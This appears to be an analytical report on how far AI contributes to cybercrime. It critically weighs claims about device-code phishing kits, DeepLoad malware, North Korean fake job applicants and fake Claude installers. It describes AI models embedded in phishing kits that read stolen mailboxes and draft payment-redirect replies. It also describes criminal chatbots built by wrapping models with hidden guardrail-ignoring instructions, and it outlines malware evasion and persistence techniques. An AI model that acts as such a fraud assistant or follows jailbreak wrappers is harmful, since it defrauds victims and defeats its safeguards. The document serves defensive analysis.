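Other attackers wrote no message at all. Proofpoint's *Device Code Phishing is an Evolution in Identity Takeover* describes a criminal group, TA4903, that sent blank emails with a PDF attached. Another campaign impersonated a United States federal court, also with a blank email. Proofpoint suggests that the senders had automated part of the work and either didn't bother to write a message or forgot to. They presumably didn't consider polished prose essential to this technique.

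### Trials of AI-written phishing

To find out whether AI-written emails persuade more people than human-written ones, researchers have to send both kinds to comparable groups, because incident counts can't show the difference. The trials below predate 2025 and tested much weaker models than attackers can use now, so their results are best treated as historical.

In 2023, IBM sent an email written by its own experts and one written by ChatGPT to about 1,600 employees of a healthcare company. The experts' email drew clicks from 14% of recipients and ChatGPT's from 11%.

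Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) divided 101 participants into four groups in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. The AI system researched its targets online before writing to them.

| Type of email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
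| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

Each group had about 25 people, so the margin of error on the higher rates is around 20 percentage points. The trial supports the conclusion that a personalised email works far better than a generic one, but it was too small to show that AI and experts were equally good. Even a rough match matters, because few criminals are expert writers, and those who are can't write to thousands of people individually.

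Both trials measured success by clicks, and neither involved device codes. A device-code victim also has to enter a code and approve a sign-in. The attacker's page has to guide the victim through those steps, so its design may matter as much as the email.

### AI or rentable kits

EvilTokens is a subscription service that supplies phishing pages, hosting and tools for collecting tokens, so customers need little technical skill. Its sellers offered 44 ready-made email themes, according to IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026), and Huntress found that they also ran a 24-hour support team.

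The timing suggests kits like this one were the immediate cause of the surge. EvilTokens' first public advertisement appeared on 16 February 2026. Huntress saw the first related break-in three days later, and the large wave began on 2 March. By then, language models had been able to write decent phishing emails for about three years without a comparable surge in device-code attacks.

In March 2026 Microsoft led an operation against Tycoon2FA, a popular phishing kit that stole logins by relaying them through an imitation sign-in page. Phishing linked to the kit later fell by 92% from its 2025 level. Proofpoint reports that the kit's operator then began selling device-code phishing as well, and some customers probably switched to that technique as a result. But Microsoft found no sign that Tycoon2FA's customers had moved elsewhere at anything close to their former scale, so these switches are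 unlikely to account for most of the rise in device-code phishing.

AI's larger contribution may have been to the kits themselves. Writing for Push Security in *Browser threat landscape*, Green (2026) counted more than 25 device-code kits by August, up from one or two in January. Green attributes the increase to "vibe coding", or having an AI model write software from plain-language requests. Phishing developers used to work hard to disguise their code. According to Green, nearly every kit in 2026 is full of long comments and clearly named functions, apparently because replacing a kit has become easier than hiding it.

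Proofpoint agrees that most of the activity involves vibe coding, but is less sure how the kits multiplied. Its researchers saw about seven variants that looked nearly identical in one 10-day period in April. Proofpoint says it is unclear whether most of the developers copied an existing kit and altered it, or gave similar requests to a model and received similar code. It sees a strong possibility that EvilTokens was copied from an earlier kit and that other criminals are now using AI tools to copy or update EvilTokens. Many of the operators left stolen data or their own usernames exposed online because they hadn't secured their AI-built control panels.

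Criminals can spread a technique quickly just by copying each other. Proofpoint compares device-code phishing with ClickFix, which only a few criminals were using in 2024 but which spread across the criminal market in less than a year. Security researchers had published working tools for device-code phishing from 2021 onwards, including one that automated the whole sign-in process. A criminal developer in 2026 could have built a kit from these tools without AI, though perhaps not as fast.

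Jalisco, a kit that ReliaQuest identified, requests a new code when the victim opens the page and gives the attacker a web portal, probably for managing compromised accounts. Both are ordinary software features. Dilgen and Vaughn discuss Jalisco alongside "AI-powered" kits and say it pairs naturally with them, but they give no evidence that AI wrote it or runs inside it.

Many of the March attacks ran through Railway, a legitimate hosting service where developers can set up software by describing what they want to an AI assistant. Microsoft called the attackers' infrastructure "AI-driven". Huntress tried Railway's AI features and found that they would make setting up such infrastructure very easy, but it did not see the attackers use them.

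No one has measured what would have happened without AI, so any estimate of how much it contributed is a judgement. Rentable kits and codes generated when the victim reaches the page probably explain most of the increase in attacks. AI probably explains a good part of why so many kits appeared so quickly. The evidence that AI-written emails drove the surge is weaker, because many of the messages used the same two pretexts and some had no text at all.

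AI's role is clearer after the attacker gets in. A stolen mailbox may hold years of correspondence, and the fraudster has to find a conversation in which someone is about to pay an invoice. *A real Microsoft page, a real code, and a stranger* (Heaton, 2026) describes how the AI assistant included in EvilTokens read the mailbox and identified who approved payments and where a false invoice was most likely to succeed. Green reports that Kali365, another kit, uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to rate conversations for their fraud potential and draft replies that redirect a payment. Jamie Levy of Huntress estimates that AI cuts this work from hours to minutes.

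This evidence suggests that AI also helps fraudsters after the victim has typed in the code, whereas ReliaQuest's evidence places most AI use near the start of an attack. It is still consistent with ReliaQuest's view that the methods themselves are familiar, because fraudsters already read mail and drafted replies by hand.

Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) announced on 22 September that the company and its partners had disrupted the EvilTokens service. Heaton reports that they seized 50 websites and that London's Metropolitan Police arrested two men and released them on bail. Device-code phishing has continued since the operation. In early December, Ofonagoro (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Device Code Phishing Campaign Hits 305 Organizations*, reported that Huntress had linked attacks on 305 organisations to the technique. Resetting passwords was not enough, so administrators also had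 to remove the devices the attackers had registered.

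## Malicious code written or disguised with AI

Attackers can use an AI model to write a malicious program, or to alter one so that security software doesn't recognise it. ReliaQuest thinks AI helped to write several web shells and a password-stealing program, and that attackers used AI to disguise DeepLoad, a new kind of malware that arrived inside thousands of lines of padding. The two uses need separate evidence, because a working program may have no disguise, or one made with an ordinary tool.

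### Why altered code gets past scanners

The simplest way to recognise a malicious file is by its hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so security companies share the hashes of known malware, and a scanner can check a new file against a very long list of them almost instantly. Changing one character gives the file a completely different hash, so an attacker can defeat this check by adding a single space.

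Signatures are harder to evade. A signature describes a distinctive part of a program, such as an unusual run of instructions, and matches any file that contains it. To evade it, the attacker has to rewrite that part, which takes a programmer some time but an AI model very little. An attacker using a model could make a new version for every victim, and a signature that defenders wrote after the first attack might miss the second.

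Padding leaves the harmful instructions unchanged but makes them a tiny share of a file that otherwise looks dull and harmless. A human analyst also has far more to read.

Disguising malicious code with AI doesn't change what the program does. A web shell still has to take instructions from the internet and get the server to carry them out, and a password stealer still has to open the place where the browser keeps passwords. Behavioural detection, which judges a program or account by what it does, looks for such actions. For example, a web server that suddenly requests a list of the network's administrators is suspicious whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

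### The SAP NetWeaver incidents

The flaw in these incidents, CVE-2025-31324, was in Visual Composer, a part of SAP NetWeaver for building business applications without programming. Visual Composer accepted uploaded files without checking who had sent them. Unit 42 (2025), the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that anyone who could reach the upload address could send a web shell, which the server often saved in a folder open to web browsers. The attacker then opened the shell in a browser and ran commands with the rights of the SAP administrator's account.

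SAP rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity. Visual Composer is an optional component, but Onapsis' *Active Exploitation of SAP Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2025-31324, SAP Security Note 3594142)* (2025) estimated that at least half of SAP's Java-based systems had it. Onapsis specialises in protecting SAP software.

ReliaQuest's 2026 report describes one incident in which every web shell had a random eight-character filename but contained the same code. In other incidents, the attackers put the same shell in the same folder on six to eight machines within hours. They ran identical commands on every machine to find out which account they controlled, which other networks trusted the victim's, and who the administrators were. On one machine, the first command ran 60 seconds after the upload.

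The web shell that ReliaQuest examined was only a few lines long. It took a command, ran it and displayed the result. Its comments explained even obvious steps, such as reading the output, and ReliaQuest considers such comments a sign of AI.

The report doesn't date these incidents, but most probably happened more than a year before it came out. ReliaQuest (2025) investigated attacks of this kind on several customers in April 2025 and published its findings on 22 April, and SAP released a patch two days later. According to SecurityWeek's *SAP Zero-Day Targeted Since January, Many Sectors Impacted* (2025), Onapsis found that attackers had already started probing vulnerable systems on 20 January. Unit 42 saw web shells from mid-March, and Rapid7 (2025), another security company, saw break-ins at its customers from 27 March.

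Rapid7 also listed several web shells with random eight-letter names, which match ReliaQuest's description. This suggests that the incidents happened in the spring of 2025, over a year before ReliaQuest presented them as examples of how attackers use AI. Some could have happened later, because a criminal group posted a working exploit on 15 August 2025, and Onapsis' *Threat Actors Exploiting CVE-2025-31324 After Public Release of Exploit by ShinyHunters* (2025) recorded more successful attacks afterwards.

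The comments could also have come from copied code. ReliaQuest's 2025 account, which doesn't mention AI, says many of the shells shared code with a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers publish their work. People who publish example code have a good reason to comment it, and an attacker who copies the code gets the comments too. ReliaQuest doesn't say whether the commented shell was one of these, and its 2026 report doesn't mention the repository. On the published evidence, copying explains the comments at least as well as AI does.

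If AI did write the shell, it saved the attackers very little work, because the difficult part was finding and exploiting the flaw. Onapsis told SecurityWeek that the exploit it had analysed showed "highly-advanced knowledge of SAP".

These incidents are also a poor example of code that changes for each target. Renaming a file doesn't alter its hash, so if the shells were identical, anyone who had found one could have searched for the others. ReliaQuest published the hashes of two shells in April 2025 so that defenders could search for them. The attackers' behaviour was recognisable too, as Rapid7's list of relevant alerts included some for commands that look up administrators and trusted networks.

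### What the 60 seconds measured

ReliaQuest measured the 60-second gap from when the web shell reached the server, after the code had been written. The gap would have been the same if the attacker had spent a week writing the code by hand. AI could only have shortened the work before the upload, which ReliaQuest did not measure.

The interval alone is fairly weak evidence even that scripts ran the first commands, as ReliaQuest says, because a person with a prepared list could paste in a command within a minute. The repetition is much better evidence, since a script runs the same commands in the same order every time and hardly anyone would type them that way on machine after machine. ReliaQuest acknowledges that attackers have long used such scripts.

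In one of the 2025 cases, by contrast, the attacker waited several days after the break-in before taking the next steps. ReliaQuest suspected a broker who breaks into networks and sells the access. It also linked the ransomware groups BianLian and RansomEXX to separate incidents involving the same flaw, so the pace probably depended a good deal on who the attacker was and what they wanted.

### Longer programs with the same comments

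ReliaQuest found similar comments in two programs that would have taken more work to write. One was a web shell with a login screen, a file manager and a window for typing commands. In the published excerpt, some names in the code are meaningless strings, a common way to make a program hard to follow, yet plain English comments beside them explain what the code does. Whoever prepared the file probably didn't read it closely. They may have used a model's output, or they may have downloaded the code, since criminals were sharing web shells with this many features long before language models could write them.

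The other was a credential harvester, a program that collects the passwords people enter on a fake page. ReliaQuest thinks it probably belonged to the extortion group ShinyHunters. The excerpt identifies the victim's browser, with a comment describing this step and an emoji next to each browser's name. ReliaQuest treats the emojis as a further hint of AI because chatbots use them freely. But the program records the emojis as part of the browser label, so the programmer may have added them to make the results easy to scan.

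The excerpt also contains a mistake. It checks for Chrome before Opera, and because Opera also identifies itself as Chrome, the program would record Opera users as Chrome users. This wouldn't matter to a thief who wanted passwords, but it suggests that nobody tested that part carefully, which is common with both AI-written code and hurried human work.

### How DeepLoad got in and came back

DeepLoad is the report's main example of disguise. SecurityWeek reports that the security company ZeroFox described it in February 2026 as a set of tools for stealing cryptocurrency. ReliaQuest then saw it used against businesses, in what it believed was the first DeepLoad campaign, and published the details on 30 March.

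The attackers used ClickFix, a trick in which a web page shows a fake error message or a fake human-verification test. The page tells the visitor to fix the error or pass the test by copying a line of text, pasting it into the Windows Run box or a terminal, and pressing Enter. This runs a command that downloads malware. The trick avoids several ordinary defences because there may be no attachment for an email filter to inspect, and the command comes from the computer's own user.

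ClickFix, which depends on persuading someone to paste a command, doesn't require AI and was already common. ReliaQuest says it delivered 59% of the top malware families in 2025. *What's Trending* (Bartkus, 2026) links it to nearly 28% of the defence-evasion activity ReliaQuest saw between March and May 2026. Microsoft has reported campaigns that used it to steal browser passwords and access tokens from companies.

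A ReliaQuest researcher told Infosecurity Magazine that DeepLoad's victim probably reached the page through a hacked website or a manipulated search result (*DeepLoad Malware Combines ClickFix With AI-Generated Code to Avoid Detection*). *DeepLoad Malware Pairs ClickFix Delivery with AI-Generated Evasion*, by McCabe and Currie, describes what happened after the victim ran the command.

The command scheduled a task that would keep restarting the attack, even after a reboot. The computer then fetched a loader, a script that unpacks and starts the main malware. Almost all of the loader's lines stored short pieces of text under names resembling routine Windows administration. One name included the address of Windows Update, which the script never contacted. A short routine at the bottom decrypted the malware in the computer's memory. The decrypted program never reached the disk, so a scanner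 that checks files could not examine it.

DeepLoad then ran inside the Windows process that manages the lock screen. Each time it ran, it used a standard Windows feature to rebuild the component that put it in that process, and saved the component under a random name. Attackers can therefore give every victim a different file without using AI.

A separate program was already stealing passwords saved in the browser, and a malicious extension captured others as the user typed them. When someone plugged in a USB drive, the malware copied more than 40 files onto it, disguised as installers for programs such as Chrome and Firefox.

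Defenders removed the scheduled task and the temporary files, and the computer looked clean. Three days later the password stealer returned without anyone clicking on anything. The attackers had left an instruction in Windows Management Instrumentation, which administrators use to run commands automatically when a chosen event occurs. Windows stores these instructions separately, and many clean-up routines don't check there.

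The reinfection probably caused defenders more trouble than the padding did, and ReliaQuest gives no specific evidence that AI was involved in it. The padding also did little to hide what DeepLoad did once it was running. Windows can log a script's commands as they run, so the padding doesn't hide them. The lock-screen process doesn't normally contact the internet, so a connection from it is a good reason to investigate.

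### Whether AI wrote the padding

McCabe and Currie have "high confidence" that the attackers used AI to build the padding. They argue that there was too much of it for a person to have written, and that its quality and consistency point to AI. They concede that a template-based tool could have produced it, but don't explain which aspect of its quality rules out such a tool.

The volume makes it unlikely that someone typed the lines by hand, but a programmer can write a short script that prints thousands of lines, and in the 1990s virus writers already had tools that inserted junk instructions automatically. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2025) lists junk code as an established technique. Its examples include the group APT38, which added thousands of blank lines to scripts to push the harmful part out of sight. Intezer's *Babble Babble Babble Babble Babble Babble BabbleLoader*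 describes another loader full of randomly generated text and code that never runs.

Consistent lines are weak evidence of AI use here, because a template would also produce them. Their likelihood ratio, in the sense described earlier, is probably close to 1.

The lines that ReliaQuest published look more like the output of an automatic generator than of a language model. Their names combine real Windows commands with options that those commands don't accept. For example, a command for checking a file's digital signature has an option that belongs to scheduled tasks. A script that picked commands and options at random would often produce such mismatches, while a language model trained on many Windows scripts would usually pair them correctly, unless the attacker had asked for nonsense.

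Two neighbouring lines each store a few letters and digits that mean nothing alone. When the two are joined and decoded from Base64, a standard way of writing data as text, they spell the beginning of a function (a named block of code). Some of the "meaningless" lines may therefore contain pieces of a real program. An ordinary script could cut up and scatter such a program without making an error. Two lines are too few to be sure, and the fragments could be decoys.

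An attacker might well have had a model write the generator. That would be a sensible use of a model, and the generator's output would probably show no trace of it. The published evidence strongly supports automatic generation but doesn't justify high confidence that AI was used. ReliaQuest's analysts have seen the whole file, though, and may have better reasons than the ones they gave.

The OECD's *AI-Obfuscated DeepLoad Malware Steals Credentials via ClickFix* (2026), an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, later presented the inference as fact, stating that the malware "employs AI-generated obfuscation". The entry's summary is itself labelled as written by AI.

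McCabe and Currie warn that AI would let the attackers update DeepLoad often and eventually tailor the padding to each victim's systems. A simple generator can also produce a new version in seconds, but all its versions follow the same pattern, so defenders can write a signature for it. A model could vary the structure too, or imitate the scripts that a particular company's administrators use. That would disguise the code much better, but the published lines show no sign of it.

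### Clearer cases of AI-written disguise

Better evidence than the number of lines comes from two programs that attackers linked to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that one of them, CANFAIL, had comments that identified unused blocks of code. Google's analysts infer that the attacker asked a model for a lot of inactive code and that the model labelled it. Such labels serve no purpose in the output of a junk-code generator, and a person who wants the filler to look real has no reason to add them.

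The other program, LONGSTREAM, contained working but irrelevant code for administrative tasks, and checked 32 times whether the computer was on daylight saving time. The irrelevant code is coherent, which suggests that an AI model wrote it, but the repeated checks could have been copied and pasted.

Some malware contacts an AI model while it is running. HONESTCUE sends requests to Google's Gemini for ways to disguise its code, so in principle it could look different each time. Google says this kind of work is often experimental. Relying on a model also makes the malware dependent on an outside service, whose owner can close the account.

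For Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), McBroom searched Palo Alto Networks' records for 405 samples of AI-related malware and found only 12 on customers' computers. The rest were mostly demonstrations by researchers, tests of security products, and ordinary malware with an AI brand name. The company's products raised alerts for all 12, and none required a new method of detection. McBroom concludes that AI changes how the code is written but not how it runs.

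Seven of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers think was written partly with AI. Its developers compiled all seven within six days in January 2025, which McBroom takes as a sign of AI-assisted development. It may be, but a programmer making small changes can easily compile seven versions in a day without AI.

The study supports the view that behaviour remains recognisable, but is less informative about how common AI-written malware is. The records from customers' computers ended in June 2025, nine months before ReliaQuest reported the DeepLoad campaign. McBroom also searched for exact hashes. If an attacker had used AI to rewrite one of the 405 programs for each victim, each copy would have had a different hash and the search would have missed it.

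## False job applicants, phone fraud and fake AI software

DeepLoad's operators had to trick someone into pasting a command before their disguised code could run. Several of ReliaQuest's other cases depend almost entirely on this kind of deception. An employer hires a North Korean worker who is using a false name, an employee follows a caller's instructions, or a developer installs software that looks like Claude.

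### What North Korean workers gain

For years North Korea has placed programmers in remote jobs at Western companies under false names, mainly to make money. The FBI estimates in *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) that the state takes 85–90% of what they bring in. According to a US Treasury figure in Baker McKenzie's *Multiple governments issue joint alert on North Korean IT workers*, the schemes generated nearly $800 million in 2024.

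GitLab, which hosts programmers' code, found one manager's financial records in a private project on its own service. The manager's cell earned $1.64 million between the start of 2022 and September 2025, or about $14,000 a quarter for each member. The cell's target was $1.88 million.

Workers can also take whatever an employer lets them see. Most have to record their screens so that their managers can check on them, which is why the FBI says they almost always take company data. Some later use it for extortion. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced prison terms of 108 and 92 months for two men who ran the American end of one scheme (*Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*). Someone overseas had used that scheme to take export-controlled files from a Californian defence contractor.

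That scheme brought in about $5 million from more than 100 companies, or roughly $50,000 each. In another case, which Otto (2026) describes in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*, prosecutors allege that workers collected about $3 million from more than 70 companies between 2019 and 2025, or roughly $43,000 each. A full-time software developer in the United States usually earns more than either amount in a year, so many of the jobs were probably short or part-time. Workers who keep losing jobs have to keep applying for new ones, and AI makes applying easier.

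Nobody knows how many of these North Korean workers there are. CrowdStrike counted more than 320 infiltrated companies in a year, an increase of 220%, according to Apostol's *North Korean Spies Infiltrated Over 320 Companies via GenAI-Backed Remote Work Scams* (2025). Some of that increase may come from employers learning what to look for. ReliaQuest's 2026 report gives no total, but an earlier ReliaQuest report, Wirth's *Identifying North Korean Insider Threats*, put the number among the company's own customers at over 25 within a few weeks.

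### Photos, résumés and documents

ReliaQuest has seen AI used in every part of the job application. Operatives alter stock photographs or generate new faces, then make several pictures of the same invented person. One worker's website claimed experience on more than 25 software projects and included a real graduation photograph edited to include him. It also had testimonials from supposed colleagues, one of whom had apparently misspelled his own name, David. ReliaQuest thinks the misspelling may have been a deliberate attempt to seem human. Language models rarely misspell common names, so a person probably typed or edited that line.

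The security company Nisos found that personas from 2022 had cartoons instead of photographs, those from 2023 had faces pasted onto stock photographs, and those from 2024 had faces blended with stock photographs using AI.

Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes how operatives prepare fake job applications. They ask a model for names that suit a given nationality and have it list the skills that job advertisements require, so they can invent a career history to match. They have also used a face-swapping app to put their own faces into stolen identity documents.

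GitLab found a team that had automated most of this. Its software collected photographs, swapped faces to make new headshots, added these to fake passports, and opened email and networking accounts. By September 2024 the team controlled 135 fake identities, although only a little over 40% of its attempts to pass identity checks succeeded. The team used AI mainly to make the faces. It got the passports from an illicit document service and ran the accounts with ordinary scripts.

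A job application doesn't have to be very convincing to succeed. Huntress's *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers* (DPRK means North Korea) describes two people who had jobs in health care and claimed to be Chinese. Both had apparently photographed the back of the same identity card. Their electricity bills, supposedly from China, contained misspellings and links to a power company in Arizona.

Once employed, the workers use chatbots to write messages, translate documents and answer technical questions. According to Fortune's *North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded* (2025), CrowdStrike found that this also helps them hold several jobs at once. ReliaQuest expects AI to raise the number further.

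It may, but in October 2026 the FBI said that workers were increasingly paying freelancers in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or nearby countries to do the job instead, for a fraction of the salary. The cell in GitLab's case had its worst quarter in the summer of 2025, when chatbots were already widely available. GitLab suggests that employers had become more alert, though the cell had also just lost one of its steadier earners.

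### Live face-swapping in interviews

Face-swapping software replaces the face in each frame of a video with another, keeping the speaker's expressions. ReliaQuest says that a year before its report, the swapped face often broke up when someone moved or the light changed. Software can now make a convincing swap from one photograph, and voice changers can hide an accent. ReliaQuest concludes that video interviews are no longer a reliable check. It is judging what the software can do, as it doesn't describe any interview in which an applicant used it.

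Other investigators do have examples. Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK's IT contracting scams* (2025) mentions recordings of suspected North Korean personas using real-time deepfakes in interviews. Unit 42 examined a case in which a Polish AI company interviewed two deepfake candidates. The interviewers suspected that one person had played both, partly because the candidate seemed much more confident the second time. Unit 42 found that the details matched known North Korean methods, though this doesn't confirm who was responsible. In June 2026 Nisos infiltrated a cell that relied on AI in its interviews, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*.

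None of these accounts includes a success rate, and some signs suggest that a face swap often isn't enough. Nisos' chief technology officer told NBC News that it took only minutes to recognise one applicant as a fraud, although an ordinary recruiter would probably need longer. One employee in Huntress's cases was reluctant to appear on camera and refused to show the room.

Huntress also found a video capture device on that employee's laptop, which the computer treated as a webcam. CrowdStrike has seen the same trick since May 2026. Such a device can feed a face swap into a meeting, but it can also transmit a worker's real face. The employer's laptop is usually in an American home, and a worker overseas needs a way to appear on its camera, so the device alone doesn't prove that the worker used a deepfake.

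The laptop is in an American home because employers check where their staff connect from. Helpers in the United States run "laptop farms", where they keep the machines online for workers abroad to control. In the case Otto describes, investigators searched more than 40 homes and seized about 187 computers, an average of fewer than five per home. That fits the FBI's observation that workers now prefer more farms with fewer laptops in each.

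The helpers' duties have grown. The FBI says North Korean workers pay Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews, take urine tests and give fingerprints. A group of governments also warned of both manipulated video and hired stand-ins in *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). The FBI attributes the greater use of helpers to better detection, pressure from the police and the wish to hold more jobs. If face-swapping were enough to get workers through interviews, they would have less reason to pay someone else to attend, though they would still need helpers to give fingerprints.

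### One identity per application

ReliaQuest also says that these workers have become less likely to reuse an identity, and now tend to use a different one for each job application. Being able to create personas quickly could well have this effect. Suppose that reusing an identity adds a 10% risk that an employer will recognise it, and that recognition would waste 20 hours of work. Reuse then wastes two hours on average, so it saves time if a new identity takes a week to build, but not if it takes ten minutes.

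ReliaQuest has only "moderate confidence" that AI is behind the change. It presents the change itself as something its researchers have seen, but publishes no count of identities or applications.

Figures from other investigators suggest that fraudulent applicants reuse identities rather than creating a new one for each application. *Okta warns of North Korean fraud in remote tech hiring* (Salivio, 2026) reports that Okta linked more than 130 personas with approaches to over 5,000 organisations, or nearly 40 organisations per persona. According to NBC News, the network that Nisos investigated for three months had at least 20 operatives, who had applied for at least 160,000 jobs, which would have required as many identities if each were used only once.

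Microsoft reported in March 2026 that operatives were reusing AI-generated personas across applications, sometimes putting slightly different versions of one photograph on résumés with different names. Group-IB, another security company, found an archive of persona packages that operatives had maintained and possibly passed to each other. In GitLab's cases, one man ran at least 21 personas, while another, still active in December 2025, focused on a few detailed ones.

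False job applicants have good reason to keep an identity, because a model can write a résumé in minutes but can't produce a networking account that someone opened ten years ago. The FBI says workers pay to use other people's accounts because these often contain years of genuine activity.

ReliaQuest may have seen cells that work differently from the others. It may also have seen only part of what each persona did. If an identity approached one of its customers and 50 other companies, that customer's records alone would make it seem to have been used only once. Even where identities do change faster, AI may not be the cause. The FBI says workers go through accounts and addresses quickly because platforms keep banning them. AI has probably made it easier to replace a banned identity, but there is only weak evidence that workers in general now use a new identity for each application.

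### The ShinyHunters phone calls

ShinyHunters' usual fraud starts with a phone call. The caller gains an employee's trust, for example by posing as the IT help desk, and sends the employee to a page with the company's branding. There the employee either signs in or approves an app through OAuth, the standard behind the screens where users choose whether to let an app read their files. Approving the app gives it an access token, and multi-factor authentication doesn't help against this, just as it doesn't help against device-code phishing.

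ReliaQuest tracked the web domains behind these pages. New groups of domains appeared daily, with names that suggested sign-in pages or passkeys. The attackers had also started putting the victim company's name in front of the domain they registered instead of inside it. A domain's owner can add such a prefix without registering anything more, so a company that watches new registrations for its own name can miss the address.

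These observations are good evidence of an organised operation, but not of AI use. ReliaQuest accepts that scripts could have produced the names. It argues that AI matters more for filling the pages with convincing text, but says only that AI "can" do this. Its evidence that the group uses AI is mainly the password harvester with the emojis, which it thinks is probably the group's.

ReliaQuest cites reports by others that the group's operators have used commercial voice agents that adapt their script to the target's answers. A voice agent turns speech into text, uses a language model to choose a reply, and reads the reply aloud in a synthetic voice. A practised fraudster can also handle an awkward question, perhaps better, but only on one call at a time, so the main benefit to the group would be making more calls.

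ReliaQuest adds that even where AI use can't be proven, the pattern is "consistent with" what it saw elsewhere. This adds little, because polished calls are also consistent with practiced callers, and criminals were talking employees into giving up access long before voice agents existed. Call recordings or customer records from the companies that sell the agents would be much better evidence. Investigators may have only sign-in logs, which look the same whether a person or a machine made the call.

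ReliaQuest lists voice agents among the tools of North Korean operatives in its closing chapter, but its account of the worker fraud mentions only voice-changing software. This software alters a human speaker's voice and doesn't decide what to say. Voice cloning differs from both because it imitates a particular person. Microsoft says criminals have used it to impersonate executives on the phone.

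### Fake Claude installers and extensions

ReliaQuest reported two Claude-themed campaigns whose victims were developers looking for Anthropic's software. In one, Mac users clicked on sponsored search results and reached fake installation guides with commands to copy. In the other, Windows users got a malicious extension for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. The extension started its malware from the editor's own process, so the activity resembled normal development work. Some versions set Windows' built-in antivirus program to ignore them and ran again each time the developer opened the editor.

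In the other campaign, attackers copied Anthropic's genuine installation instructions. In ReliaQuest's Windows example, the false web address differs from the real one by two punctuation marks, and ReliaQuest thinks it unrealistic to expect users to notice. The attackers can't have used exactly that address, because no public website can have its ending. ReliaQuest may have changed it for safety, in which case the address they used could have been easier to spot. The Mac version checked whether it was running on the kind of test machine that security researchers use, and if so, it stopped quietly so that the test found nothing wrong.

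A web page that tells visitors to paste a command into a terminal should seem strange to most people, who never open one, but developers use terminals all day. Many legitimate tools, including Anthropic's, install with a single copied line that downloads a program and immediately runs it, with no obvious chance to inspect it first. A developer who follows the same steps on a fake page installs malware. People installing a new product are also less likely to know what the real page looks like.

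GitLab has evidence from a separate North Korean operation in which fake recruiters ask job applicants to run a programming project that contains malware. Running a stranger's code is a normal part of a technical interview. One operative's notes listed more than 1,000 targets, of whom 209 had replied and 88 had run the project, or 42% of those who replied.

Developers' computers are valuable targets because, according to ReliaQuest, they can hold source code, keys to cloud services, and credentials for the systems that build and release software. An attacker with those credentials might be able to add malicious code to a product and reach everyone who installs it. ReliaQuest doesn't report that this happened in the Claude cases, or say how many developers were deceived.

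### Whether AI-branded bait counts

The Claude cases could arguably be counted as AI-enabled attacks. Demand for AI products has grown faster than companies can approve them, so many employees look for installation instructions on their own. Jia calls this an "adoption gap", and it might not be as large for any other kind of software. The attackers may also have used AI to write the fake guides.

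Still, the attack would work the same way under another name. DeepLoad's operators disguised files as installers for Chrome and Firefox, and the fake recruiters needed only a plausible job. Other criminals exploit the reputation of AI companies without offering any software. Otto reports a government warning about North Korean hackers who pose as prospective employers, including AI firms, to steal data and cryptocurrency from job seekers. ReliaQuest tells companies to watch for imitations of Copilot and ChatGPT as well as Claude.

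The Claude cases therefore belong in a separate count of attacks that exploit the demand for AI. That count would help a company decide how its staff should install new tools. Separating these cases can change the totals a lot, because ordinary malware with an AI brand name was one of the main things McBroom found in a search done for Unit 42.

People also miscount when they assume that a convincing fake must be a deepfake. In November 2026, the FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* described a group that had stolen more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months. The hackers take over someone's messaging account and invite that person's contacts to a fake video meeting. The target sees a familiar face, is told there is a problem with the sound, and follows instructions that install malware. Meanwhile, the hackers record the target's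 webcam to use on the next victim.

The familiar face is usually real footage of an earlier victim, and the FBI seized more than 900 such videos. The group has begun to make deepfakes of well-known people in the industry, which lets it impersonate someone whose computer it has never broken into, but the FBI says the scheme still relies "overwhelmingly" on genuine video. The full headline of The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026) therefore overstates AI's role by attributing the thefts to "Deepfake Video Calls".

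## What attackers buy and what AI saves them

The hackers in the FBI's case paid nothing for most of their video because they recorded it themselves. Other criminals buy access to AI, and ReliaQuest's researchers collected sellers' asking prices from dark-web forums. The report includes no confirmed sales, but one forum user claimed to have spent $500 on an account.

### What is for sale

The cheapest product is a subscription to a criminal chatbot. ReliaQuest found versions of WormGPT offered for $15 or $50 a month, depending on the plan. The original WormGPT came out in June 2023, ran on a freely available model and closed that August, after a journalist had identified its creator. Other sellers have used the name since. According to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), today's versions share no code with the original and are often thin layers over models such as Grok and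 Mixtral. The seller adds hidden instructions to ignore the model's guardrails, so subscribers are mostly paying for a prompt and a login page. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks traced two such chatbots to Grok and Mixtral, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*.

These chatbots typically cost €60 to €100 a month, according to The Record, though some sellers charge €5,000 for a private installation. CyberScoop's *Underground AI models promise to be hackers ‘cyber pentesting waifu’* describes one chatbot with lifetime access from $220 and a free one that took less than five minutes to set up. The products differ too much for these figures to show a trend. The lifetime offer costs about as much as 15 months at $15 a month, and many of these services probably don't last that long.

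Face-swap software costs much more, at $800. Criminals want it partly to pass the identity checks of banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, which ask new customers to show a document and their face on camera. An account in someone else's name can receive stolen money, so passing one check might earn back the $800. ReliaQuest considers the discussions of deepfakes and identity fraud the most mature of those it read.

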